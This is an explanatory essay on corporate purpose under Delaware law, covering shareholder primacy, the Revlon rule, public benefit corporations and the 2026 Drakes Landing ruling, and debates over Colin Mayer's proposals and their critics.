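# Corporate purpose and whether profit-seeking companies can be steered toward the public good

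## What are company directors legally bound to pursue?

Corporate purpose is the reason a company exists, as stated by its charter or its leaders. In American law, the usual answer has been that a business corporation exists to make money for its shareholders. Some economists and lawyers disagree, arguing that companies should exist to solve problems for people and the planet, with profit as a result rather than the aim. Colin Mayer's book *Prosperity* (2018) is the best-known statement of this view. Critics doubt that a company will keep to such a purpose once it becomes expensive.

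The dispute now extends to companies that build artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have charters that name a benefit to humanity. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that Anthropic was planning one of the biggest stock market listings in history as a company with such a charter. How much such a charter can achieve depends a good deal on what duties directors have, to whom they owe them, and who can sue to enforce them.

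### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders supply a company's capital. In return, they get votes in the election of directors and a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. They do not run the business. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, reproduced by the legal publisher Mondaq, gives that role to the board of directors, which manages the company's affairs or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board appoints managers, who do the daily work and answer to it. Delaware law matters well outside the state because most large publicly traded US companies are incorporated there.

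Directors control other people's money, so the law places them under duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, known as fiduciary duties. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, restated these duties in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and keep their private interests out of the decision.

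Cook wrote that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximize the company's value over the long term for the benefit of its stockholders. Under this legal rule, known as shareholder primacy, directors may look after stakeholders, meaning the workers, customers, suppliers, neighbours and others whom the company affects, but only as a means to that end.

### Dodge v. Ford and the business judgment rule

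The classic statement of the rule came from Michigan a century earlier. In 1903, according to Financial History (2022), Henry Ford could not pay the car-parts makers John and Horace Dodge for their first deliveries, so he gave each brother 5% of the new Ford Motor Company. The company later paid large special dividends, but Ford stopped them in 1916 and announced that he would reinvest the profits, hire more people and cut car prices.

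The company could easily have paid larger dividends. According to *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Ostrander, 1919), it had a surplus of almost $112 million, including nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds, and could expect a profit of more than $60 million in the coming year. Ford planned instead to roughly double the plant, build a smelter to cast parts directly from iron ore, and cut the price of each car by $80. The Dodge brothers sued, complaining that Ford was turning the company into a "semi-eleemosynary institution", meaning a partly charitable one.

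The shareholders won their dividend, but the case became famous for the Michigan Supreme Court's statement that a business corporation is set up and run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Directors, the court added, must use their powers to that end. Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous. That criticism has some merit, because the court could have ruled on narrower grounds. Justice Ostrander quoted older authorities that allowed courts to intervene when directors withheld a surplus so large that refusing to share it was an abuse of their discretion. Linda Kawaguchi notes that lawyers widely cite the case for the principle of shareholder profit but still argue about the purpose of a corporation.

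The brothers also asked the court to stop the expansion, but it declined. Law students therefore learn two rules from the case, as in Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*: a corporation's purpose is profit for its shareholders, but courts do not interfere with its directors' business decisions.

That restraint is called the business judgment rule. Under a standard definition quoted by the law firm Jones Day in *New York Bankruptcy Court Approves Insider DIP Litigation Financing* (2026), a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's best interests. To overturn a decision, a shareholder has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing gross negligence, which in company law means something close to recklessness. Showing that the decision turned out badly is not enough. Likewise, under an older New Jersey case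 that Ostrander cited, directors' honest decision to retain profits was final even if it later proved "injudicious".

Shareholder primacy and the business judgment rule together leave a board more room for social spending than either would suggest alone. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the ordinary position: directors may consider other groups to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests. A board that pays above the market wage, or gives money to the schools near its factory, can explain that good pay keeps experienced staff and that a well-run town supplies future staff. The explanation may be optimistic, but a court will not check the forecast, provided that the directors looked into the matter and had nothing personal to gain.

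In day-to-day business, the law constrains the reasons directors give more than their actions. They cannot safely announce that they are giving away shareholders' money for its own sake. Ford seems to have come close to doing so. The legal scholar Todd Henderson, whom Kawaguchi quotes, ranked the testimony in the case among the worst ever given by a corporate defendant. A better-prepared witness might have described the price cuts as a way to sell a million cars a year, which the company did hope to do.

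### When price must come first: the Revlon rule

Directors have much less discretion when their company is up for sale. The leading case concerns the cosmetics company Revlon, which MacAndrews & Forbes, a holding company, tried to buy in 1985 against the wishes of the board. The directors adopted a "poison pill", which gave shareholders the right to sell their shares back to the company at a large premium if a hostile bidder acquired a large enough stake. They also had the company offer to buy ten million of its own shares. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.*, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted both measures as reasonable responses to a bid that the board considered grossly inadequate (Moore, 1986).

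Then the bids rose, and a break-up of the company became inevitable. The board made an agreement with a rival bidder, Forstmann Little, that effectively ended the contest, and defended the agreement partly as a protection for investors who held Revlon's notes. Moore held that the board had breached its duty of loyalty by favouring the noteholders, whose contracts already fixed what they were due, at the shareholders' expense. Once the company was for sale, the directors' role had changed from defending the business to being "auctioneers" who had to get the best price.

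Under this case, therefore, a board defending a company that will carry on can consider stakeholders if shareholders receive some related benefit, but it cannot do so during an auction. The difference makes some sense, because the usual justification for treating staff or customers well is that shareholders will benefit later, and that doesn't apply to shareholders who are about to take cash and leave.

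Lawyers call directors' duties in a sale or other transfer of control "Revlon duties". The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Revlon Duties* (2022), summarizes them as a duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the best price available. Instead of presuming that the directors acted properly, judges apply "enhanced scrutiny", asking whether the board pursued a reasonable end by reasonable means. Directors can still make debatable tactical choices, but they cannot choose a different end. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, as saying that a board may not ask which bidder would be the more responsible steward for employees, communities or the environment, because "dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered".

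The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 is an example. People argued about what his ownership would mean for public debate, but because Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation and Musk was paying cash, the board had no legal basis for accepting less money from an owner it thought better for users. When Musk tried to withdraw, the directors went to the Court of Chancery to hold him to the agreed price.

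Many US states have tried to soften this result with constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider stakeholders, usually when the company may be sold. Delaware has never adopted one for ordinary corporations, but created a separate kind of company instead.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. The form's value depends on the details of its rules, which are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

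A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, religious, technological or of some other kind, and no official judges whether it is worthwhile. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, names access to products that promote eye health, while the insurer Lemonade names insurance with charitable giving built in.

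Section 365(a) then requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the named benefit. The subchapter does not weight or rank these interests, so a board that gives 90% of its attention to returns and one that gives 30% could both say they are balancing them.

Section 365(b) protects the directors in two ways. First, a director owes no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Second, a safe harbor treats directors as having fulfilled their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision fails this last condition only if no sensible person would approve it.

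Section 365(c) gives directors further protection. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the mission, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance the two does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of two other provisions, which let a company free its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. Founders can remove this last protection in the charter.

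At least every two years, a PBC's board must also send stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore chooses the standards and also judges whether the company has met them. The Delaware Code does not require the company to publish the statement, but a charter or bylaws can require public release, more frequent reports or certification by an outside body.

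People often confuse PBCs with certified B Corps. "B Corp" is a label that B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, awards to companies after examining their social and environmental practices. PBC is a legal status that a company acquires by writing the necessary words into its charter. Some PBCs have sought B Lab's certification, but the law does not require it, and CNA points out that the law does not require an independent audit of the mission either.

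### Who can sue, and who cannot

Under section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, alone or as a group, may sue to enforce the balancing duty. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% and shares worth $2 million. The threshold can therefore be much higher for a private company than for a listed one, a difference that is lost when news reports shorten the rule to "2% or $2 million", as they often do. If a private PBC is worth $50 billion, plaintiffs need to own roughly $1 billion of its stock, but they need only $2 million once the company lists its shares.

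The wording has also become stricter. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) let stockholders above the threshold bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. The present version, from 2020, bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any type of action.

The people a company's purpose is meant to benefit therefore have no way to enforce it under the statute. Customers, workers and people who live next to the plant cannot sue, and neither can members of the group that the charter names as the beneficiary. Small shareholders can sue only if enough others join them. A foundation or founder with a large stake might well care more about the mission than the return, and would be the natural plaintiff. But investors with 2% of a valuable company mostly bought their shares to make money, and it is not obvious why they would sue to enforce a purpose that would reduce their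 returns.

### The first test: Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

For thirteen years there was almost no case law on these provisions. Etsy, the online marketplace, cited legal uncertainty as one reason it did not become a PBC in 2017. On 29 July 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled on the duties of PBC directors in a change of control, and *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the ruling as the first written decision on the subject.

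MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends to international students so they can study in the United States. Its own loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and an attempt to raise new equity had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered help. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million, Cook recounts, and together they owned 25.5% of its shares. Tilden Park had also nominated two of its directors. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, the funds proposed $20 million of financing and the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later changed to $2.25. The share price in MPower's previous funding round, in July 2021, was $15.50. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake to about 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%.

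The board handed the decision to a committee of three independent directors. They hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, told the adviser to look for similar sums on less dilutive terms, and gave outside bidders from 6 to 15 March to respond. A group of existing shareholders offered $20 million, which the adviser rejected. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for one. The committee approved the transaction on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The approved version also gave the funds seven board seats and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring of managers. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued.

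Had MPower been an ordinary corporation, the Revlon rule would have applied, and the committee would have had trouble defending the low price and the missing vote. Cook distinguished a standard of conduct, which sets what directors should aim for, from a standard of review, which a judge applies afterwards. Delaware judges had tended to conflate the two. Revlon cannot bind a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a standard of conduct, because a board cannot both put price first and balance it against other interests. But part of Revlon may still apply as a standard of review. Cook suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but he left open whether this test applies.

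Cook did not need to decide, because the safe harbor resolved the case. The plaintiffs had to allege facts showing that the committee fell outside it. They conceded that the committee's members were disinterested and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They complained that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer. Cook reasoned that this concerned only the shareholders' financial interest. PBC directors have to inform themselves about three interests, so a plaintiff who attacks their preparation must address all three. He read the condition about sound judgment as a test for waste, which a plaintiff meets only if the company got essentially nothing for what it gave, and MPower had received its money. The claim against the two funds for assisting a breach also failed, because directors whom the law deems to have done their duty have committed no breach.

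Law firms vary in their enthusiasm for the result. National Law Review tells founders that a PBC board need not accept the highest bid if doing so would undermine the mission, and calls this a meaningful advantage. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect significant protection for boards that act in an informed and disinterested way. Gibson Dunn is more cautious. It warns that a trial-level court decided the case on the complaint alone, that the plaintiffs had conceded a great deal and never asked to inspect the company's records, and that an appeal could change the law.

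The decision benefited two creditors who took control of the company cheaply, while the shareholders lost their argument about price. The plaintiffs also argued, too late, that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook dismissed this as an unsupported assertion, as the rules of pleading allowed. The decision therefore does not establish that the committee ever considered the students whom MPower exists to serve.

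### A permission more than a command

Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, wrote after the ruling that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The claim that they "can" looks well supported. If a board turns down a profitable contract because it would damage the company's stated mission, a disappointed investor has very little basis for a legal challenge, provided the directors studied the question and had no private stake in it. After Drakes Landing, this seems to hold even when control of the company is changing hands.

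The "must" is much weaker. If the same board signs the contract and lets the mission suffer, the same safe harbor protects it on the same conditions. Owning a lot of stock that the contract will make more valuable does not by itself make the directors conflicted. The people harmed cannot sue. A shareholder with 2% could, but would have to show that the board was uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed to the deal. Even then, if the charter shields directors from damages, the most the shareholder could usually get is a court order to stop or undo the decision.

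Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) still elect the board, and in an ordinary PBC nothing prevents them from choosing directors who favour returns. They can also vote to convert the company into a conventional corporation. Until 2020 this required a supermajority, but according to Gibson Dunn, Delaware removed that requirement as part of making PBCs easier to use.

How PBC boards have used this freedom is an empirical question. Founders who want a binding duty rather than a permission must write it into the charter. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law gives them some scope to do so, because it lets a charter change what the board may decide and who decides it. For example, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

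## What is the case for building a public purpose into the company itself?

Delaware lets founders choose a public purpose for their company. Colin Mayer, an economist and former dean of Oxford's Saïd Business School, wants all company law to start from purpose. In *Prosperity*, he says business courses usually begin by teaching that companies exist to maximize shareholders' profit, which he calls fundamentally wrong.

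Mayer's main target is the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1970 that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while staying within "the rules of the game". Friedman was not consistent about what the rules were. Davies (2022), in *Shareholder Voice and Corporate Purpose*, points out that they seem to cover only competition and fraud in one passage, but also include the law in general and ethical custom in another. On the broader reading, Friedman's manager and Mayer's would often behave alike, but they would disagree about harm that is profitable, legal and accepted by custom.

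### What shareholders own

Mayer (2020), in *The Future of the Corporation and the Economics of Purpose*, traces shareholders' rights to an analogy with personal property. On this view, people who pay for a company's assets should control the company, just as people who buy a car or a washing machine control it. Mayer doubts the analogy was ever good and thinks it is getting worse. A technology or drinks company depends heavily on its employees' skills and its relations with suppliers and the public, which investors did not finance and the company does not own. Companies also affect far more people than personal possessions do.

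Economists usually leave it to governments to correct externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Mayer thinks externalities largely result from where the law draws the boundary of the company. Since the law created the corporation, it could redraw that boundary and give owners responsibilities towards the people their company affects, as well as rights over its property.

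This is a reasonable criticism of the analogy, but it does not settle who should make the company's final decisions. Shareholders are paid last, which is the traditional reason for giving them the votes. Mayer also has to show that governments cannot deal with the harm from outside the company.

### Why regulation may not be enough

Companies usually pursue profit while governments set rules to stop them causing harm in the process. Mayer thinks this arrangement is breaking down for several reasons. Regulators know less than the companies they oversee, so companies can get round the rules or even use them to keep out new competitors. The traditional tools of economic regulation rely on the value of plant and machinery, but companies' assets are increasingly brands, reputation and knowledge. Regulators used to concentrate on protecting customers, but now they also have to consider workers,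 communities and the environment. They also work within national borders, while many of the companies they regulate operate across several countries.

Mayer gives medicines as an example. Developing a drug costs a great deal, but making another dose costs very little. If companies could charge only what each extra dose costs to make, they would not pay for the research, so governments grant them patents and let them charge monopoly prices for some years. Some patients and health systems then cannot afford drugs that would be cheap to supply. Mayer sees similar economics in news and social media, where companies often cover their fixed costs by selling advertising or customers' data, which creates other problems.

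Mayer (2023), in *Are Moral Firms Committed Firms?*, adds the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the opioid crisis to the list of regulatory failures. Because he doesn't trust the goodwill of corporate leaders either, he turns to corporate law. These failures don't show that a corporate purpose would have worked better, though, and Mayer himself asks whether it would have prevented the worst abuses of the financial crisis.

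In *The research background to the final report*, Mayer (2022) keeps a role for regulators, who would decide which harms companies must put right. Regulators would still know less than the companies, but Mayer hopes that companies whose own aims match the public's will have less reason to exploit that advantage.

### Why a purpose has to bind

Mayer also thinks companies themselves would gain from being able to make binding commitments. An employee may spend years learning skills that are useful at only one firm, and a customer may buy a machine that only its maker can service. Both take risks that a contract cannot fully cover, and they will take them more readily if they trust the company to keep its word.

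Companies find it hard to earn that trust because their policies can change with their shareholders. A hostile bidder can buy the company, or a hedge fund can buy a block of shares and persuade other investors to join it in demanding a new strategy. Mayer observes that investors may sincerely support a board's purpose and then drop it when someone offers more for their shares.

Mayer's favourite example of a purpose that people believed is Novo Nordisk, the Danish insulin maker. The company first defined its purpose as helping people treat type 2 diabetes, with or without insulin, and later as helping them avoid it. It worked towards this with doctors, universities, local communities and governments. Although prevention could reduce insulin sales, Mayer says the company flourished because it became a trusted supplier of health products and advice. A single case chosen by an advocate cannot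 show how much of the growth came from the purpose. Mayer also acknowledges criticism of the company's insulin prices.

Most purpose statements inspire less confidence. *Prosperity* quotes two as lacking conviction, one from Formica Group about saving energy and one from the arms maker Lockheed Martin about treating employees fairly. Mayer (2023), in *The Purpose of Corporate Purpose Statements*, sets out what would make them more than "cheap talk". The board would approve the statement with shareholders' support, consult the people affected, choose measures of success and publish the results. It would align managers' pay with the commitments, estimate what they cost, and make a business case for them. The company would also name someone to hold the board to account. This last step seems the most important, since a board that answers to nobody for its purpose can quietly relax the others.

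### The formula and the reforms

Under Mayer's definition of corporate purpose, companies should "produce profitable solutions to the problems of people and planet" and should not "profit from producing problems" for either. The first requirement leaves them very free, because almost anything people will pay for solves some problem. Mayer even accepts a company that aims for maximum profit, provided it meets the second requirement, which is therefore the main limit on what companies may do.

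Under the second half, Mayer would still let companies close factories, lay people off and build roads through the countryside if they pay to repair the damage or compensate for it. He thinks those that cannot afford to should stop. He argues that a company that bears these costs can remain accountable to shareholders alone, because its profits no longer come at anyone else's expense.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, spent four years working out what this would require. Mayer was the academic lead of its programme, the Future of the Corporation. The British Academy (2019) published eight principles, and the British Academy's *Policy & Practice for Purposeful Business* (2021) turned them into proposals. The main changes are these:

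| Area | Shareholder primacy | Mayer and the British Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Directors promote the company's success for its shareholders | Directors have a duty to set a purpose and carry it out |
| Ownership | Shareholders have rights | Long-term holders of large blocks of shares also take responsibility for the purpose |
| Governance | Boards align managers' interests with shareholders' | Boards align strategy, culture and pay with the purpose |
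| Measurement | Accounts cover financial and physical assets | Accounts also cover effects on people and nature, and profit is net of the cost of repairing harm |
| Finance | Investors' returns come first | Investors supply money for as long, and at as much risk, as the purpose needs |

The Academy used the UK as its example. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering other groups. The Academy suggests changing the section so that companies must state a purpose in their articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter. The Act already permits purposes other than the shareholders' benefit, although official guidance implies that this option is meant for charities and community interest companies.

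Shareholders who adopt a purpose can remove it by a supermajority vote, as Davies notes. Anglian Water, a regional utility, has written a purpose into its articles, and its head of sustainability told the Academy that new owners could not buy the company and change the purpose. That seems too confident, because a buyer of the whole company could remove the purpose by the same vote unless the articles gave somebody else a veto.

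Other proposals concern who owns companies and how they raise money. According to a reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists, *Prosperity* recommends that boards of trustees safeguard a company's purpose and that long-term "anchor" shareholders get extra votes. Mayer's models include foundation-owned companies such as Bosch and Carlsberg. He would also end the tax advantage of debt. Companies can deduct interest, but not dividends, from taxable profit, which encourages them to borrow more and leaves them with less capital to absorb a shock.

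In a 2020 YouGov survey for the Academy, 44% of British business leaders agreed with its definition of purpose. The Academy takes this as a sign of appetite for change, but that is a minority, and leaders can agree with a definition without changing how they run their companies.

### Profit after the cost of harm

The change to accounting goes furthest because it would alter what counts as profit. Suppose a firm reports a profit of 100 but leaves behind pollution that would cost 130 to clean up. Under Mayer's rule, the firm has made a loss of 30. It must set money aside for the clean-up, so it has nothing to pay out to shareholders. If better equipment could prevent the pollution for 60, the firm would buy it and make a true profit of 40. Managers would therefore have a financial reason to prevent pollution, whether or not they cared about the environment.

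This works best for harm that is certain, visible and repairable. Rare catastrophes are much harder to account for. Suppose the same firm causes no pollution, but runs a small risk each year of an accident that would cost 50,000. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected harm is 50, and the firm still makes a profit of 50. If the probability is 1%, the expected harm is 500, and the firm makes a loss of 400. The firm breaks even at 0.2%.

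We could not learn from experience which figure was right. A firm with a 0.1% yearly risk of an accident has a 98% chance of getting through twenty years without one, and a firm with a 1% risk still has an 82% chance. Because a clean record is likely either way, whether we judge the firm profitable depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The firm's managers would probably supply the estimate, and they have an interest in a low one.

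Other people would also bear most of the cost of an error. The accident would cost 500 times the firm's annual profit, and shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they invested. Mayer says companies should make provision for harm they anticipate, but a firm that sets aside 50 a year would have only 1,000 after twenty years.

Someone would also have to decide which harms count. The Society of Professional Economists' reviewer asks who would judge whether a factory's noise or traffic was excessive, and whether a successful firm would owe anything to workers who lost their jobs at a rival it had beaten. The reviewer would leave these boundaries to democratic politics. Mayer claims that his definition of profit removes the need to trade one group's interests against another's, since no group gains at another's expense. But people would still have to make those trade-offs when they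 decided what to count as harm and what price to put on it.

### Davies's five objections

Davies, an emeritus professor of corporate law at Oxford, thinks the legal proposals in *Prosperity* face a dilemma. If shareholders only want money, they will ensure that any purpose statement doesn't reduce profits. If they also want social benefits, they can already tell the board to pursue them. A duty to state a purpose would be largely ineffective in the first case and largely unnecessary in the second. Mayer sorts Davies's criticisms into five objections and answers each.

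Davies reads the book as a proposal to compel companies to adopt a purpose with a social or communal element, and he objects to that. Mayer replies that he never proposed this. He wants the law to make a company's purpose credible, whatever purpose it chooses, and he considers a purely commercial purpose as valid as a social one.

Davies also disputes Mayer's claim that the reform is "embarrassingly simple". He argues that shareholders, and the directors who answer to them, would not adopt meaningful purposes, and he has some good evidence from Britain and France. An Act of 1862 required British companies to state their objects, and courts treated transactions outside those objects as void. Lawyers responded by drafting longer and longer lists, and eventually added a clause allowing any other business that the directors thought advantageous. Once the courts accepted this wording, the restriction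 had practically no effect. In France, a 2019 law lets companies adopt a *raison d'être*, a statement of principles. By October 2021, 68 of the 120 most traded companies in Paris had done so, but only 14 had put the statement in their statutes, and even those 14 statements contained little that could constrain the business.

Mayer answers that adoption is not his concern, since he does not want to force purposes on unwilling shareholders. For willing shareholders, Davies himself describes a simple method. A company can create a "golden share", give it to a suitable guardian, and require the guardian's consent for any change of purpose. This needs no new law, although Mayer thinks Davies underestimates the supporting work on governance, measurement and enforcement.

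The third objection is to protecting directors from shareholders who dislike the purpose. Davies thinks this would mean weakening shareholders' powers to remove directors, give the board instructions, call meetings, accept takeover offers and set profit-related pay. He expects it would be costly and only partly effective, and that no legislature would agree to it. Mayer says he wants more accountability to shareholders. This is hard to reconcile with a passage Davies quotes from *Prosperity*, where Mayer writes that a company can do great good "once freed from the shackles of particular interest groups", including shareholders. The Society of Professional Economists' reviewer also read the book as a call for more autonomy for managers.

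A related objection is that the book comes close to treating the company as separate from its shareholders, with managers who serve its purpose rather than their own interests. Mayer replies that his theory belongs "firmly in the shareholder, proprietary, principal-agent, capitalist camp", in which the company's goals are the same as its shareholders'.

Davies's last objection is to having a court or regulator approve each company's purpose. He argues that a light review would change little, while a strict one would let the state decide private companies' aims. Mayer replies that he wants the opposite, a wide variety of freely chosen purposes. Mayer is more convincing about what the book means, and Davies concedes that state control would go against its philosophy. But Davies's point was that the purposes would be empty without such control, and Mayer's reply doesn't rule that out.

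Part of the dispute is about what Mayer originally proposed. He told Davies that the rule against profiting from harm came from the British Academy and was not part of the book's definition of purpose, although his 2020 article credits both halves of the definition to both the book and the Academy. Davies replied in *A response to 'The Purpose of Corporate Purpose Statements'*, a post on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog, that this looked like a "post hoc rationalisation". He noted that the book's opening pages promise to deal with corporate harm, and that the Academy did put compulsory purposes on the agenda. He added that a compulsory purpose would do very little for outsiders injured by a company, who need tort law and regulation.

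Mayer's reply makes his position more coherent but also less ambitious, because it lets companies bind themselves to a purpose without requiring them to. In *Are Moral Firms Committed Firms?* he had called it a mistake that corporate law does not require companies to specify a purpose. Only a requirement would affect reluctant companies, and Davies's evidence suggests that they would meet it with wording that doesn't constrain them. Mayer also concedes that large companies may be unable to commit themselves while their rivals profit from causing harm.

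### If purpose pays anyway

Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, offers a less demanding case for purpose in *Grow the Pie* (2020). The "pie" is the value a company creates for everyone, including shareholders. Edmans argues that a company that tries to grow the pie will usually earn more in the long run than one that aims directly at profit. The British Academy cites the book and his 2011 article on employee satisfaction and share prices as evidence on purpose and performance.

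This view is attractive because it needs little legal reform. The business judgment rule already protects spending of this kind. Directors may need better information, more patience and pay that rewards long-term results, but their legal duty does not have to change.

The argument from long-run profit usually holds, but not always. Under today's accounting rules, the polluting firm makes a profit of 100 and can prevent 130 of damage by spending 60. If a better reputation then brings in an extra 70, its profit rises to 110, and Edmans and Friedman would both approve. If the reputation is worth only 20, profit falls to 60. Prevention is still clearly worthwhile for society, but long-run profit no longer gives the firm a reason to do it.

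A board in that position has to give a reason other than profit. It also needs either shareholders who accept the lower return or a legal structure that lets it overrule them. Mayer's accounting would give the board a financial reason again by charging the firm for the damage, but only if somebody makes the firm use it.

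## Why do critics expect boards to choose profit anyway?

Suppose a chemical plant earns $100 million a year and does $200 million of harm to people who own no shares in it. A cleaner process would eliminate the harm but reduce earnings to $40 million. Mayer would want the board to switch, because that would cost shareholders $60 million but spare other people $200 million of harm. Some critics think making that choice isn't the board's role, while others think the board could switch but expect that it won't.

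### Spending other people's money

Friedman objected in 1970 that managers lack the authority to clean up the plant more than the law requires. If they do, he argued, they spend money that belongs to someone else: the shareholders if profits fall, the customers if prices rise, or the staff if wages fall. In effect they are collecting a tax and deciding how to spend it, although nobody elected them. In his view, shareholders who care about the river can donate their dividends instead.

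The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that managers work for the owners, but dispute his claim that the owners' desires "will generally be to make as much money as possible". Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would not want her company to do the same.

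Donating the dividends works well enough for charity, because a dollar does the same good whoever gives it, but it works badly when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. The plant's shareholders get an extra $60 million from the dirty process, but they may be unable to undo $200 million of harm with it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could spend the profit on gun control, but not selling the magazines might be more efficient.

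This reply to Friedman works only when managers know what shareholders want. Managers have a mandate if shareholders voted for the clean process or bought shares in a company whose charter promised it, but not if they only assume shareholders would approve. Even a shareholder vote doesn't give them a mandate from customers or staff, who may bear part of the cost.

### Two goals and no measure

The finance scholar Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager cannot maximize two things unless someone decides how much of one to give up for the other. Without such a rule, a manager who is supposed to serve shareholders, staff and neighbours can defend almost any decision as serving one of them. Jensen wanted managers to maximize a single measure, the long-run value of the company.

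His argument is more an objection to vague instructions than to social aims. If the owners decide that each dollar of harm should count as 50 cents of lost profit, the plant scores zero with the dirty process and $40 million with the clean one, so the manager again has one number to maximize. Delaware's public benefit corporation law doesn't provide a single number to maximize, because it leaves the weights to the directors.

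Even with an agreed weight on the harm, somebody has to measure it. The economist Jean Tirole, also writing in 2001, thought measurement was the harder problem. Suppose two managers each report a profit of $40 million. One switched to the clean process, while the other kept the dirty one, lost $60 million through carelessness, and claims to have spent it on protecting the neighbours. If the pollution causes an illness that takes ten years to appear and has other causes too, the board may be unable to tell which manager reduced the harm.

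A board that wanted only profit could judge both managers by the target, which each missed by $60 million. It could also use the share price, which reflects investors' estimates of the company's future profits. No market produces a similar estimate of the neighbours' future health.

The same gap makes the manager's pay hard to design. A bonus based on profit rewards the dirty process. A bonus for something easy to count, such as filters installed, rewards installing filters whether or not they work. A fixed salary avoids both distortions but gives the manager no financial reason to do either job well. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, apply this point to AI companies whose directors can override investors. They argue that because benefiting society is an open-ended goal, a company cannot design incentives that would make directors pursue it.

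A company's purpose is probably best stated as a prohibition. An inspector can check whether the plant uses a banned process, and a customer can see whether Walmart stocks a certain magazine. The manager then earns as much as possible within the rule, just as Friedman's manager does within the law. But such a rule covers only the harms its drafters foresaw. Hart and Zingales doubt that a founder could write a charter covering every future choice, since the right decision will depend on circumstances that are hard to describe in advance. A charter that names a benefit to humanity covers every choice, but nobody can readily tell whether the directors have complied.

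### Who appoints and pays the board

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, would not expect a board to choose the clean process even if it could measure the harm perfectly and the law allowed that choice. As Fried and Reiter summarize their argument, investors appoint the directors, and directors' pay often depends on the share price, so directors have reason to favour shareholders when interests conflict.

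A chief executive who owns 1% of the plant would have a $1 million share of its yearly profit with the dirty process and a $400,000 share with the clean one. If she switched, she would also risk a revolt by investors. The neighbours would gain far more than the shareholders would lose, but they have no votes and do not set her pay. She might still switch out of conscience, but a reform that depends on conscience will work least well when the sacrifice is large. Those are the cases that matter, because she needs no new freedom to help the neighbours when doing so is cheap or profitable.

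Bebchuk and Tallarita go further and call reliance on such discretion "substantially counterproductive". They fear it would make corporate leaders less accountable to shareholders, and that hope for voluntary protection would delay laws that could actually protect people. The second fear seems more serious for the plant's neighbours, because a law against the dirty process would help them regardless of what the chief executive owned.

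Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) restates the law firm's view that companies urgently need to abandon shareholder primacy. Mayer can answer the critics more directly, because his reforms would also change how companies pay managers and who chooses the directors. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against proposals that only give boards more discretion, which is roughly what Delaware did for public benefit corporations.

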